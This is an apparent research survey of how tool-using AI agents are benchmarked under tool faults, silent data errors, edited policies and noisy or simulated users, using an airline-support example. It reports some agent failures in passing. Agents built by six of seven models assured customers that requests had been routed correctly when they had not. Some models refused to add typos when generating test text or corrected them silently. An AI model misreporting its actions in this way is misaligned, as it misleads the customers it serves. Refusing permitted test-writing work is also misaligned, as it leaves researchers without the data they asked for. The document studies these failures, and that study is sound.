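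Adding a tool can make a task harder or easier. A hotel-cancellation tool gives the airline's agent one more option to rule out but doesn't change the right outcome. A second flight-cancellation tool that issues travel credit instead of a refund is a fair test only if the agent can find out how the two tools differ. False tool descriptions, such as those in *AgentPerturb*, raise the same issue as misleading documents. Extra tools may make a task easier when some tools are faulty. Qwen3-4B's success rate under faults was 20.1% with the standard tools and 31.9% with five alternatives added, although the second test also blocked some tools on purpose.

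### Silent errors that no agent could catch

Suppose the booking lookup reports a business-class ticket, but the ticket is really economy and none of the policy's other conditions for cancelling is met. If the agent can't discover the error by reading anything else or asking anyone, it can't distinguish this case from one in which the ticket really is business class. It will behave the same way in both cases, although the policy allows cancelling only the business-class ticket.

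Let s(true) be the agent's success rate when the record is correct and s(false) its success rate when the record is wrong. Since no single action is right in both cases,

s(true) + s(false) ≤ 1.

An agent that correctly cancels 95% of real business-class tickets can succeed on at most 5% of the false ones, so the test would penalise it for handling real tickets correctly. As with an outdated policy document, the test is fair only if the agent can check the ticket's class against another source, such as a second database, a dated receipt or a customer who knows it.

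Zhang and colleagues list stale values among silent errors but leave them out of *RITE* because their agents have no dated evidence that would show a value to be old. ToolMaze puts a clue in the corrupted result, such as an internal contradiction or an impossible value. This makes the test fair but provides little evidence about errors that look plausible.

Even when evidence exists, the agent needs a reason to look for it. If 5% of lookups were wrong at random, an agent that made every lookup twice would get two wrong results only 0.25% of the time, but it would make twice as many calls. If the errors came from an outdated copy of the database, both lookups would return the same wrong value, and the second would not reveal the error. Correlation therefore limits double-checking just as it limits retrying. Testers should say which results are important enough to check and how many extra calls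 they consider reasonable.

Tian and colleagues require every faulty task in ToolBench-X to be solvable. A program ran the expected recovery on each of 1,250 candidate tasks, and 1,142 passed. Reviewers inspected the other 108, about 9%, and revised, regenerated or removed them. Without this check, unsolvable tasks could have lowered the scores, just as invalid paraphrases do.

A second experiment suggests that most failures on ToolBench-X come from poor diagnosis. On 200 of the tasks, Tian and colleagues told each of five models what was wrong with the tools after it had failed. Accuracy rose by 25.5 to 35.5 percentage points, roughly 60% to 80% of the accuracy lost to the faults. Ten extra rounds without this information added only 3.5 to 11.5 points.

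These results show that the tasks were usually solvable once the model knew about the fault, but not that the model could have identified every fault from the evidence it had. A program that already knows the recovery path can't test whether the agent could identify the fault either, so for silent faults a reviewer should also check what would alert the agent.

### Does a higher level mean a harder test?

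Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, tries to measure the severity of tool faults with a single number, λ. The benchmark combines it with two other numbers in what Gupta calls a reliability surface:

R(k, ε, λ) = the average probability that all k runs of a task succeed,

when the request is reworded at level ε and the tools fail at level λ. Here ε is not a distance. It is a sum of weights for the kinds of rewording in use. Level 0.1 covers synonyms, date formats and the order of the details, while level 0.2 adds irrelevant information, corrections and paraphrases.

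Each λ level is also a label for a set of changes. The actual fault rates are 7.5%, 17.5% and 27.5%, and the mix of faults differs between levels. The table gives some of these faults as shares of all calls.

| | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeouts | 3.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% |
| Empty replies | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Stale data | 0% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Interface changes | 0% | 2.6% | 5.5% |
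| All faults, including other types | 7.5% | 17.5% | 27.5% |

A larger norm ball contains every smaller one around the same image, so an attacker with a higher limit can do everything an attacker with a lower limit can. The λ levels aren't nested this way, so an agent that handles every fault except stale data would do worse at λ = 0.2 than at λ = 0.3. A tester could make the levels comparable by keeping the mix of faults fixed and raising only the rate, or by adding new faults without removing old ones.

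Gupta tested only λ = 0 and λ = 0.2, on 20 tasks with two models and two agent designs, ReAct and Reflexion. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion also reviews its own failures. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, rewording at level 0.2 reduced the success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%. Tool faults reduced reliability by 7.5% for ReAct and 10% for Reflexion.

Gupta also tested fault types separately and concluded that rate limits do the most damage. Agents succeeded on 93.75% of runs with only rate limits, 96.25% with mixed faults and 98.75% with only timeouts. Each condition had 80 runs, so the counts were 75, 77 and 79 successes, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

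The simulated rate limits also differ from real ones. A real service limits a client that has sent too many requests, so an agent can often fix the problem by waiting and may make it worse by retrying at once. *ReliabilityBench* decides at random whether to rate-limit each call, whatever the agent did before, so waiting doesn't help.

### Where the rates come from

The researchers seem to have chosen all the fault rates in these benchmarks themselves. Gupta names a plausible cause for each type of fault, such as a latency spike or a suspended account, but gives no measurements from a real service to support the rates. Chen and colleagues call their default rate of 40% "intentionally severe" and acknowledge that they simulated their failures instead of deriving them from incidents. Ao and colleagues say that their error models simulate real failure patterns, but the base success rate of 0.8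 is a setting in their simulator.

Ao and colleagues compared their simulator results with results on live services. According to an online summary of *ResiliBench*, they called each candidate service 20 times, picked ones that behaved unreliably, and built eight tasks from 23 of them. When the instructions contained errors, GPT-4o-mini lost 7.8 percentage points on the live services and 5.5 in the simulator, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 21.2 and 40.1. The models ranked in the same order in both settings, but the simulator didn't reproduce the size of the losses. Because the researchers selected services for being unreliable, the test can't show how often a typical service fails.

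The fault rate strongly affects the score. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on 402 retail tasks at four fault rates. It completed about 64% of the tasks when the tools worked, 53.2% when 5% of calls had faults, 49.0% at 10%, 35.3% at 20% and 21.6% at 40%. An airline whose tools fail on 5% of calls would learn little from the result at 40%, but it could use the result at 5% if its faults were similar in type and duration to those tested. Results at several rates are therefore more useful than a result at one rate presented as realistic.

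Gupta advises developers to expect a success rate of 70% to 80% in production when a benchmark reports 90%. This advice is too general because it is based on 20 tasks and one chosen fault rate. The drop could be much smaller with reliable tools or much larger during a long outage.

ToolMaze, ToolBench-X and *RITE* avoid the problem by putting faults in every task of the faulty condition, so they measure what happens once a fault occurs. An operator who knows how often that is can estimate the overall effect. For example, if a silent error cuts an agent's success rate from 80% to 40% but occurs in only one run in 50, the average success rate is

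0.98 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.792.

The average falls by less than one percentage point, although the agent fails more than half the time when the error occurs.

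## Can changes to an agent's context be bounded, and when should its behaviour change?

Testers can limit the number of tool faults because each fault often affects a single call, but a wrong sentence in a policy document can affect every conversation until someone corrects it. The policy is part of the agent's stored context, along with the conversation so far, memories retrieved from earlier conversations, and other documents the agent can read. Testers could limit changes to this context by length or by similarity to the original, but neither limit determines whether the agent should still do the same thing.

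### A changed number and ten extra pages

Suppose a customer without insurance wants to cancel an economy ticket booked 30 hours ago, and the airline hasn't cancelled the flight. The policy allows anyone to cancel within 24 hours of booking, so the agent should refuse. If the airline changes "24" to "48", the agent should cancel the ticket and refund the card. If the airline adds ten pages about baggage instead, the agent should still refuse.

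Irrelevant pages may still distract the agent, but the number of pages is a poor predictor of how much they do. In *MUDDLE* (2026), documents on the same topic as the correct one lowered GPT-5 mini's accuracy more than random documents of the same length, which had little effect. The difference was small and varied between models. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) reports that performance fell steeply when a small share of the documents were misleading, then levelled off as the share grew. Length can matter too, since most models in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) did worse even when the input was padded with blank space.

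*Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) compared short deletions with long additions. Seven language models each read a company's documents and built a customer-support agent from them. The team then ran the same 67 support requests with five versions of the documents. Deleting decisive clauses from two rules lowered the success rate by a median of 15 percentage points. Adding dozens of unrelated documents did not lower accuracy, and neither did adding old drafts that contradicted the rules. However, the collections were small enough for the models to read every file, and the drafts carried dates or labels such as "archived", which contradictory documents often lack in practice.

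### Twelve kinds of change, tested on ten models

*AgentPerturb* is the broadest test of such changes so far. Xu and colleagues crossed four channels with three types of change. For the airline, the twelve combinations might look like this:

| Channel | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's request | No flight date | A story about last year's trip | A misspelt airport |
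| Written procedures | No instruction to confirm with the customer | An obsolete refund procedure beside the current one | "Refund, then check eligibility" |
| Earlier context | No booking number | Notes from another customer's call | A summary that gives the wrong day |
| Tool contract | A required argument left out | A second name for the same tool | A hyphen in place of an underscore |

The study used 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and 25 from Toolathlon, whose tasks use several software applications. A language model chose which parts of each task could change, and a model then wrote the edits from examples. A separate model checked whether each edit was valid, and the program replaced any that failed.

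Ten models each attempted every original task and each of its twelve variants once, with 300 variants per benchmark. The table gives the average scores for all ten models and the individual scores for four of them. The loss is the drop in score as a share of the clean score.

| | APEX-Agents, clean → perturbed | Loss | Toolathlon, clean → perturbed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten models | 70.3 → 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 → 18.4 | 26.4% |
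| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 → 29.7 | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 → 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 → 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 → 23.0 | 28.1% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest clean score of all ten models on APEX-Agents but lost 41 points when the tasks changed, while GPT-5.6-Sol lost only about 5. A high clean score therefore doesn't guarantee robustness. The average fall in points was smaller on Toolathlon than on APEX-Agents (6.6 compared with 15.3), but the average relative loss was larger because Toolathlon's clean scores were so low. The benchmarks also score differently, since only APEX-Agents gives partial credit.

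Among the five models with detailed results on both benchmarks, the most damaging changes differed between the two. On APEX-Agents, changes to the written procedures did the most damage, and redundant information was the worst type of change. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more damage than any other combination of channel and type. A company that tested its agent on one kind of work could therefore protect the wrong channel for another.

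Xu and colleagues conclude that the channel matters more than the type of change, but their evidence is thin. Changes to the same channel tended to hurt the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.37 for changes of the same type and 0.39 for changes that shared neither.

Success rates also don't measure how much longer runs can get when a task is changed. Hunyuan-3-High's successful runs on changed tasks used 73% more tokens (the units of text that models process) on average, but the median barely moved. Most runs used about as many tokens as before, and a few became very long.

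For the same model, the size of an edit to the tool contract predicted its effect poorly. Rewriting a tool's description lowered success by 21.1 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for removing a tool and 4.3 for adding a fake one. This may be because a false description triggers no error message. The comparison is only suggestive, because the 21.1-point drop is a net loss of four tasks across 19 edits, and the other two drops are one task each.

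### How far to trust the AgentPerturb scores

The clean scores are based on few tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's clean score of 28 on Toolathlon represents 7 successes on 25 tasks, each attempted once. Its relative loss was 23.6%, but would have been 11% with one fewer clean success and 33% with one more. The 25 tasks are those, out of 79, for which every run finished within the computing budget, so they may be shorter or easier than the rest. The averages over ten models are steadier, but all ten models attempted the same tasks.

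Language models both wrote and checked the edits, so some edits may have made a task impossible. Every model should fail an impossible variant, but GPT-5.6-Sol kept 94% of its clean score on APEX-Agents. So there can't have been many impossible variants there, and they can't explain why DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost almost half of its score. An edit that unintentionally changed the right answer would be harder to notice because an agent that ignored the edit could still pass, as with invalid paraphrases.

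Xu and colleagues also read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a variant after succeeding on the original. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. In two it briefly expressed doubt, and in one it stated the problem and gave up without asking the user. In 13 of the 30, it carried a corrupted value into later steps.

This suggests that the agent rarely checks what it reads, but the audit included only failures. If the agent had noticed an altered value and recovered, the run would have counted as a success and been left out of the audit. Only ten of the 30 failures came from APEX-Agents, where the model's score fell by the equivalent of all credit on about 123 of 300 variants, so the audit covers little of that loss.

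### When the agent should ask

Removing information can change what the agent should do next, even if the final answer stays the same. One *AgentPerturb* task asks how much value an acquisition adds to the buyer. The answer is

(X − Y) × Z,

where X is the buyer's value as a multiple of its earnings, Y is the multiple it pays for the target, and Z is the target's earnings. With the original figures, this is (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6 million dollars. The edit deleted X from the notes of an earlier conversation, and the agent answered 4.5 × 466 = 2,097.0, which is the price of the acquisition.

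When scoring, Xu and colleagues expect the agent to ask the simulated user for the missing figure. But in this task the figure still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could read, where a careful agent could find it. The oracle should therefore accept the right answer whether the agent asks for the figure or finds it in the deck.

An oracle that checks only completion can penalise an agent for asking questions. Liu and Han (*Asking Earns Nothing*, 2026) found this in the multi-turn part of BFCL, a popular leaderboard for tool use. Two of its four categories remove a value or a tool for one turn. The official task definition requires the agent to ask at that point, but the scoring skips the turn. The simulated user reads from a fixed script and can't answer a follow-up question, so an agent that asks twice can fail the task.

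Liu and Han paired 223 of these incomplete requests with the complete originals. They gave credit for attempting the requested action when the information was present and for holding back when it was missing. An agent that always acted or never acted would score 50%. GPT-5.4 came first of seven models at 80.7%, although it came sixth on the same incomplete tasks under the official scoring. The model with the best official score came fifth. The top five scores were within four points of each other, so their order is uncertain.

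A second experiment gives stronger evidence that the official score rewards the wrong behaviour. Adding an instruction to act without asking questions raised GPT-5.4's official scores by 13.5 to 23.5 points but did not clearly improve its decisions about when to act. The instruction also told the model to keep working and not to refuse, so asking fewer questions may explain only part of the gain.

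Sometimes the agent should hand the request to a person. One clause that Devanathan and colleagues deleted named the team responsible for exporting audit logs. Without it, the right response was to leave the team blank or pass the request to a person. For six of the seven models, the agents they built failed every such request. They sent each one to a team named only in a retired note and assured the customer that it had gone to the right place.

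To score an agent's questions fairly, testers have to decide what counts as asking. *AM-Bench* (2026) counts an explicit request to the user for information or permission, but not doubts that the agent doesn't share with the user. Testers also have to check that the information is really missing. Liu and Han inspected 231 pairs by hand and removed eight with faulty labels. In one, the edit withheld a user ID although the user was already logged in.

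The simulated user needs checking too. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, 9% of the simulated user's answers conflicted with the task. Runs with a conflicting answer scored 0.14 on average, against 0.29 for the others, but agents also tend to ask more on harder tasks, which may explain part of the gap.

Asking too often is also a fault. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tested GPT-6.1 on customer-service conversations where the next correct step was a tool call, usually one the customer had just confirmed. In 16.7% of these cases, the model wrote to the customer again instead of calling the tool. An oracle that gave credit for every question would reward this behaviour, so testers need to include complete requests as well as incomplete ones.

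### When an agent ignores a change that matters

*AgentPerturb* can't show whether an agent responds to changes that should alter its answer, because the checking model rejects any edit that makes a different answer correct. An agent could do well by being too stable, like the image classifiers that kept a digit's old label after the image had changed to show a different digit.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, found signs of this fault in several models. They stopped recorded runs partway, replaced the task description with "xxxx" and told the model it could ask for clarification. GPT-5.6-Sol still took another action in 81.3% of its responses in a simulated household and 94.6% in a simulated shop, but only 36.7% in a simulated science laboratory. In the household, the rate was 99.7% when the earlier steps suggested an obvious next action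 and 28.9% when a choice was still open.

Continuing isn't always wrong, since some actions only gather information. In a second test, the team replaced the task and kept everything else the same. This test gives clearer evidence because the old action was clearly wrong. As the team trained smaller models on recorded runs, the models generally became more likely to repeat the action that suited the old task. In one case, a model correctly restated that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding into a drawer.

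A model can understand a changed rule and still not follow it. Li and colleagues studied fast models that pick an action from a list without writing out their reasoning. After the researchers edited a policy, the models read the edit correctly but acted on it in only 22% to 72% of cases. Agents that reason before acting may do better, but asking an agent to quote the current policy is no substitute for checking what it does.

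Old documents can have a similar effect. In another part of their study, Devanathan and colleagues updated an airline's rules five times. Support agents that searched the original documents did 11 to 13 points worse on changed rules than on new ones, probably because those documents still included the old rules. The difference was only 3 to 7 points for agents whose builders condensed the documents into notes or other summaries and rewrote those summaries after each update.

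### Pairing the two kinds of test

A tester can detect both faults by pairing an edit that should leave the action alone with one that should change it. The idea draws on two older methods. The first, metamorphic testing, checks whether outputs relate as they should when the input changes. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) traces it to a 1998 proposal by T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu. For example, a program that squares numbers should return the same result for 7 and −7, and the tester can check this without knowing the correct result. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta applies the method to agents by requiring two wordings of the same request to lead to the same final state.

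The second method uses contrast sets. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), experts make small changes to test items, usually ones that change the correct label. The paper calls adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite", because they change a model's answer while the correct answer stays the same.

Let x be the original input, x⁺ a version with the same right outcome and x⁻ a version with a different one. As before, f(x) is what the agent does and y(x) is what it should do. Then

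y(x⁺) = y(x) and y(x⁻) ≠ y(x),

and the agent passes the pair if

f(x⁺) = y(x⁺) and f(x⁻) = y(x⁻).

An agent can satisfy f(x⁺) = f(x) by making the same mistake twice, and it can satisfy f(x⁻) ≠ f(x) by switching from one wrong action to another, so these checks aren't enough to show that its actions are correct.

The airline's cancellation policy is simple enough to work out y exactly. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reduces it to four conditions, any one of which is sufficient. Let h be the number of hours since booking and T the time limit. The agent may cancel if

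h ≤ T, or the airline cancelled the flight, or the ticket is business class, or insurance covers the reason.

Suppose two customers each booked a ticket 30 hours ago. Neither has insurance or has flown any part of the trip, and the airline hasn't cancelled either flight.

| Change to the policy | Economy ticket | Business-class ticket |
|---|---|---|
| None | Refuse | Cancel and refund |
| Reword every sentence but keep every condition | Refuse | Cancel and refund |
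| Add ten pages about baggage | Refuse | Cancel and refund |
| Change 24 hours to 48 | Cancel and refund | Cancel and refund |
| Delete the business-class condition | Refuse | Refuse |

Whether an edit changes the right outcome depends on the booking as well as the text. Changing T from 24 to 48 does so only if 24 < h ≤ 48 and none of the other three conditions holds. A short program can therefore calculate the right outcome for every combination of policy and booking, without measuring how much the text has changed.

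The table also shows why an average can mislead. An agent that refused every request would pass four of the five economy tests (80%) without reading the policy. If the tester paired each of those four with the 48-hour test and required the agent to pass both, the agent would score 0 because it fails the 48-hour test.

### Whether the new text is right

The tester also has to specify why the text changed. If the airline has extended the limit to 48 hours, the agent should follow the new rule. If an employee typed "48" by mistake and an official notice still gives 24 hours, the agent should notice the conflict and check before acting. The edited sentence is identical in both cases, but the agent should act on it only in the first. As with an outdated policy, the agent needs evidence, such as a dated announcement, to tell which case it is in.

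Existing benchmarks sometimes leave the correct behaviour unclear. The airline policy in *τ-bench* allows insured customers a refund if they cancel for "health or weather reasons", yet one task requires the agent to cancel insured flights for other reasons. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) treats such conflicts as cases where the written policy differs from what the company wants, and lets the agent learn the difference from feedback. Without that feedback, an agent that follows the written policy fails the task.

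### Scoring the pairs

There are two common ways to score pairs, and their results aren't comparable. Liu and Han average the success rates on the two sides. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a pair as a success only if the agent gets both sides right. Each of its 263 pairs combines a task that the agent should carry out with a slightly altered version in which it should refuse or ask. The best of 17 models got both sides right on 59.5% of pairs. In one failure the paper describes, an agent cancels a customer's flight before checking whether it can book a replacement.

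If an agent succeeds on a share a of one side and b of the other, the share of pairs on which it gets both right must lie between

max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b).

GPT-5.4 acted on 83.4% of Liu and Han's complete requests and held back on 78.0% of the incomplete ones, an average of 80.7%. With those rates, it could have handled both requests correctly in anywhere from 61.4% to 78.0% of the pairs. A score of 59.5% that counts only pairs with both requests handled correctly is therefore not necessarily much worse than an average of 80.7%.

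The agent has to complete the new task as well as abandon the old action. *Agent Skills Under Change* (2026) updated the policies for tasks from *τ²-Bench*. In 28 of 44 runs under a changed policy, the agent avoided the monitored forbidden actions, but it also completed the task in only 10 of those 28.

An agent can respond to the meaning of a change and still be sensitive to its wording. In *A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents*, Greiche, Rabbany and Puelma Touzel (2026) asked models whether a hospital should send emergency supplies to another hospital. They expected more transfers under a shared regional arrangement than under separate local ones. GPT-5.6 Terra responded in the expected direction when the prompt explained how the arrangement applied. But under one version of the local arrangement, it chose to transfer 89.9% of the time with one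 wording and at most 0.9% of the time with three others meant to be equivalent. The study was a small pilot, and no independent raters checked that the wordings were equivalent.

A pair of test cases is most informative when the two cases fall just on either side of a limit in the policy. Devanathan and colleagues include delays of 179 and 180 minutes. If a compensation rule starts at 180 minutes, an agent that wrongly applies a limit of 120 would pass a pair with delays of 60 and 300 minutes but fail this one. Devanathan and colleagues also include pairs of customers who open with the same message but have different details and need different outcomes.

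## What evidence shows that a perturbation is realistic?

Testers need evidence from outside the agent's written policy before they call a perturbation realistic. The policy can specify whether an agent should cancel a ticket, but not how often customers mistype a booking number or how often the lookup times out. Evidence may show that a perturbation can happen, how often it happens, or how much harm it does, but most kinds show only one or two of these.

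| Evidence | Can it happen? | How often? | How much harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designer's judgement | Plausibly | No | No |
| Bug reports | Yes, at least once | No | Only in the reported case |
| Interaction logs | Yes | Yes, for the service and period logged | Only if the logs record outcomes |
| Incident records | Yes | Only if someone also counts the runs without incidents | Yes, but mostly for failures serious enough to record |
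| Trials with real users | Yes | Roughly, because participants know they are in a study | Yes, if the tester scores the outcomes |

The easiest evidence to obtain is someone's judgement that a perturbation is realistic. In *perturber*, Tran (2026) describes a library of 68 text changes and marks each one as in scope if it is natural, preserves the meaning and is something "a real user could produce". That standard is easy to meet, since the in-scope changes include replacing letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, which few airline customers would do by accident. The choice of changes can also affect which model ranks higher. Tran cites a finding from *Brittlebench* that a single perturbation reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of cases.

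Bug reports are firmer evidence, because something did go wrong. But the number of reports depends on three things:

reports = calls × chance of the fault × chance that someone reports it.

A tester who chooses perturbations by counting developers' reports can get their order of frequency wrong, because some faults are easier to notice than others. Suppose that, of ten million calls, one in 10,000 times out and one in 100 returns stale data. Developers notice a stalled program, so they report one timeout in 100 but only one case of stale data in 100,000. That gives ten reports of timeouts and one of stale data, although stale data was a hundred times as common.

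Logs avoid this problem if they cover all the traffic, and *AgentNoiseBench* uses logs. Incident records could show which faults do the most damage, but the fault rates in the tool benchmarks don't seem to come from such records.

### What AgentRobustBench ties to bug reports

*AgentRobustBench* relies on bug reports more systematically than the other benchmarks described so far. Zhou and colleagues first circulated it as RobustBench-TC, in the paper *When Simulation Lies*. They took 199 tasks, each with a known correct tool call, from five existing benchmarks and applied 22 types of change wherever they fitted, which produced 3,522 altered tasks. They tested OpenAI's o4-mini and 20 models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. All 21 are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

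They linked every type of perturbation to a published study or to an issue on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. They then reread each cited issue to check that it matched the type, and replaced two that did not. One of the two was supposed to show a reworded tool description but described a fault in a scoring program. For four types, they acknowledge that no single issue matches the change exactly.

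Even the accepted matches can be loose. Three of the reports describe faults related to the tested changes but don't show that those changes occurred. In the report behind the typo test, a user's misspelling ended up in the name of a tool that didn't exist, and the program crashed, but the instructions for writing the test's typos forbid changes to proper nouns and technical terms. The report behind the timeout test describes a program that had no time limit and could wait forever, whereas the test gives the agent a clear error message. In the third report, software froze because two tools had the same name, but the test measures whether a model picks the right tool.

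The selection also reflects what was easy to simulate. Zhou and colleagues found reports of eight more kinds of failure and left them for later versions. These include stale results and tools that report success without doing anything.

### What the losses measure

The losses differed greatly between the four groups of changes.

| Group | What changed | Typical loss in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Typos, and rewordings of the request or the tool descriptions | Under 5 points |
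| Action | Extra tools with the same name or a similar purpose | 10 to 20 points |
| Reward | Misleading names or details of a tool's cost or speed | About 40 points |
| Transition | An error on the first tool call | About 30 points |

Larger models didn't reliably do better. When given misleading tool information, the 32-billion-parameter version of LoopTool lost 50.9 points, while the 8-billion-parameter version lost 42.9.

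The group averages combine perturbations with very different effects. Typos lowered scores by 3 to 13 points, depending on the model, but the observation average also includes rewordings that had almost no effect. An airline that expects many typos would underestimate the drop if it relied on the average. The figures for individual models are uncertain because, with 199 tasks, the margin of error on each model's drop from typos is about 9 points.

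The 40-point figure for misleading tool information has a more serious problem. In most of these tests, the user asks for a cheap or fast option, and a tool's name or description makes the wrong choice look attractive. Two of the six types also abbreviate the name of the correct tool. In one published example, the user asks for the capital of Brazil, and the original tool for looking up capitals is still available. The test adds a tool called "cou_info.cap" and accepts only that one, so a model that called the original tool, which was the right answer before the change, scored zero.

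Zhou and colleagues blame the model for relying on names instead of reading descriptions. But the user expressed no preference between the tools, so the model may have done nothing wrong. Averaged over the 21 models, scores fall by about 55 points for each of the two abbreviation types and about 31 for each of the other four. For o4-mini, the drops are about 60 and 13. If the abbreviation tests are invalid, misleading tool information lowers scores much less than the headline result suggests, especially for the strongest kind of model in the study.

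Among the runtime errors, models lost an average of about 15 points after a timeout, 43 after a rate limit and 49 after a login error. In every case, the scoring gives credit only for a correct retry. That is reasonable after a timeout. In one failure, a model responded to a timeout by asking the customer to send an account token again, which could not help. But the login error means that the agent's credentials are invalid or expired, so repeating the call with them would usually be pointless, and a sensible agent might report the problem instead. Some of the 30-point loss may therefore be due to the oracle.

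### A fault on every first call

*AgentRobustBench* puts an error on the first tool call of every run in this group, so the 30-point loss applies only to runs with such an error. If 2% of an airline's runs had one, the expected loss across all its runs would be 0.6 points, and using the benchmark's figure as a forecast would overstate it by a factor of 50.

The design can also understate the damage, because the fault disappears after one call and the tasks are too short to test faults that occur late in a long run. When Zhou and colleagues let a timeout recur up to three times, one small model's accuracy fell from 47.7% to 14.6%.

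### Typos that nobody typed

Language models write much of the noise in these tests, but they don't always add the errors they are asked for. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 mini for most of their rewriting but switched to an older model, GPT-4o mini, for typos. They explain that models trained more thoroughly to be helpful and safe tend to correct the text silently or refuse to add mistakes. The amount of noise in a test can therefore depend on which model wrote it, so a tester should count the errors in the text the agent receives.

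The instructions asked for two to four typos per request, regardless of length. A short request became "Pleas tell me teh definiton of teh word 'hello'", with four of its nine words misspelt. The same number of typos would be barely noticeable in a long conversation. People who type carelessly make more mistakes when they write more, so a rate per word would be more realistic than a fixed count.

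Real text messages give some evidence of what the rate should be. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) cites a finding that about a quarter of the words in them have nonstandard spelling. It therefore treats a noise level of about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, as closest to what users write, and 1 as an upper bound. But text messages contain deliberate abbreviations as well as mistakes, and customers may write to an airline more carefully than to a friend.

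The kind of error matters as well as the rate. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) compared random typos with typos designed to look human, and found that models were not equally robust to the two. A program generated both kinds, so the comparison doesn't show how models respond to mistakes that people really made. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) uses the same typo generator and bases its substitutions on keyboard layout. People in the study judged how realistic the typos seemed, but their answers don't show how often people make such typos, and the paper states that its text is not meant to represent natural writing.

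Spoken requests reach an agent with different errors than typed ones. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that when an AI transcription model rewrites speech, the agent receives the rewrite instead of the customer's own words. It cites earlier work in which transcription dropped underscores from code and replaced technical terms with similar-sounding words. An airline with a telephone service would learn little about such errors by testing its agent with keyboard typos.

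### What changes when people play the customer

The most direct evidence comes from replacing the simulated customer with a person. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, using all 165 airline and retail tasks in *τ-bench*. The team, which is not the one behind *AgentRobustBench*, recruited 451 people and gave each a customer's situation to act out. They also ran the tasks with 31 language models playing the customer, and kept the agent the same throughout.

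The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and on up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It scored higher with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people, which Zhou, Sun and colleagues call an "easy mode". Of the messages people wrote, 29.0% were short and 15.3% were polite, compared with 1.0% and 49.0% of those GPT-4o wrote as the customer. The simulators also tended to give all their details at once, while a real customer might only ask for help with a return and wait for questions.

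These differences suggest that brevity and missing details belong in a perturbation set at least as much as typos do. Because the study compared whole conversations, it doesn't show how much of the gap came from short messages and how much from frustration or vagueness. The agent could also have failed because a participant forgot part of the assigned request.

The gap between simulated and real users may be hard to close with instructions. The team told GPT-5 mini to behave more like the people they had observed and ran it on 50 tasks. Some features became more human, but the overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. A simulator can also follow its instructions perfectly and still be unrealistic. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores how well simulated users follow their instructions, and states that it does not measure human realism.

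A smaller study shows that results also depend on who takes part. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on 18 retail tasks with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Among American participants, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Differences between countries were smaller and could have been due to chance. On the full set of retail tasks, using a different model to simulate the customer changed the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

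Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulation underestimated the agent's success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderate ones. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, and 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in three of the five. The way they chose the tasks probably explains part of the first result. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task fails five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so some of the tasks it had always failed would have looked easier if rerun, even with the same simulator.

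Participants in both studies acted out someone else's problem, with no money or flight of their own at stake, so even these trials can't fully replace records of real customers.

### How the weights can decide the winner

Suppose an airline has to choose between two agents. Agent A succeeds on 95% of requests with typos and 60% of runs with tool faults. Agent B succeeds on 85% and 80%. If typos make up a share w of the perturbed runs and tool faults make up the rest, the expected scores are

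A = 0.95w + 0.60(1 − w) = 0.60 + 0.35w,

B = 0.85w + 0.80(1 − w) = 0.80 + 0.05w.

| Typos / tool faults | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 0.915 | 0.845 | A |
| 67% / 33% | 0.833 | 0.833 | Neither |
| 50% / 50% | 0.775 | 0.825 | B |

Only the assumed mix of problems changes from row to row. The agents' scores are equal when w is two thirds, so the airline doesn't need an exact estimate. If its logs show that typos make up between 75% and 95% of its perturbed runs, agent A has the higher expected score anywhere in that range.

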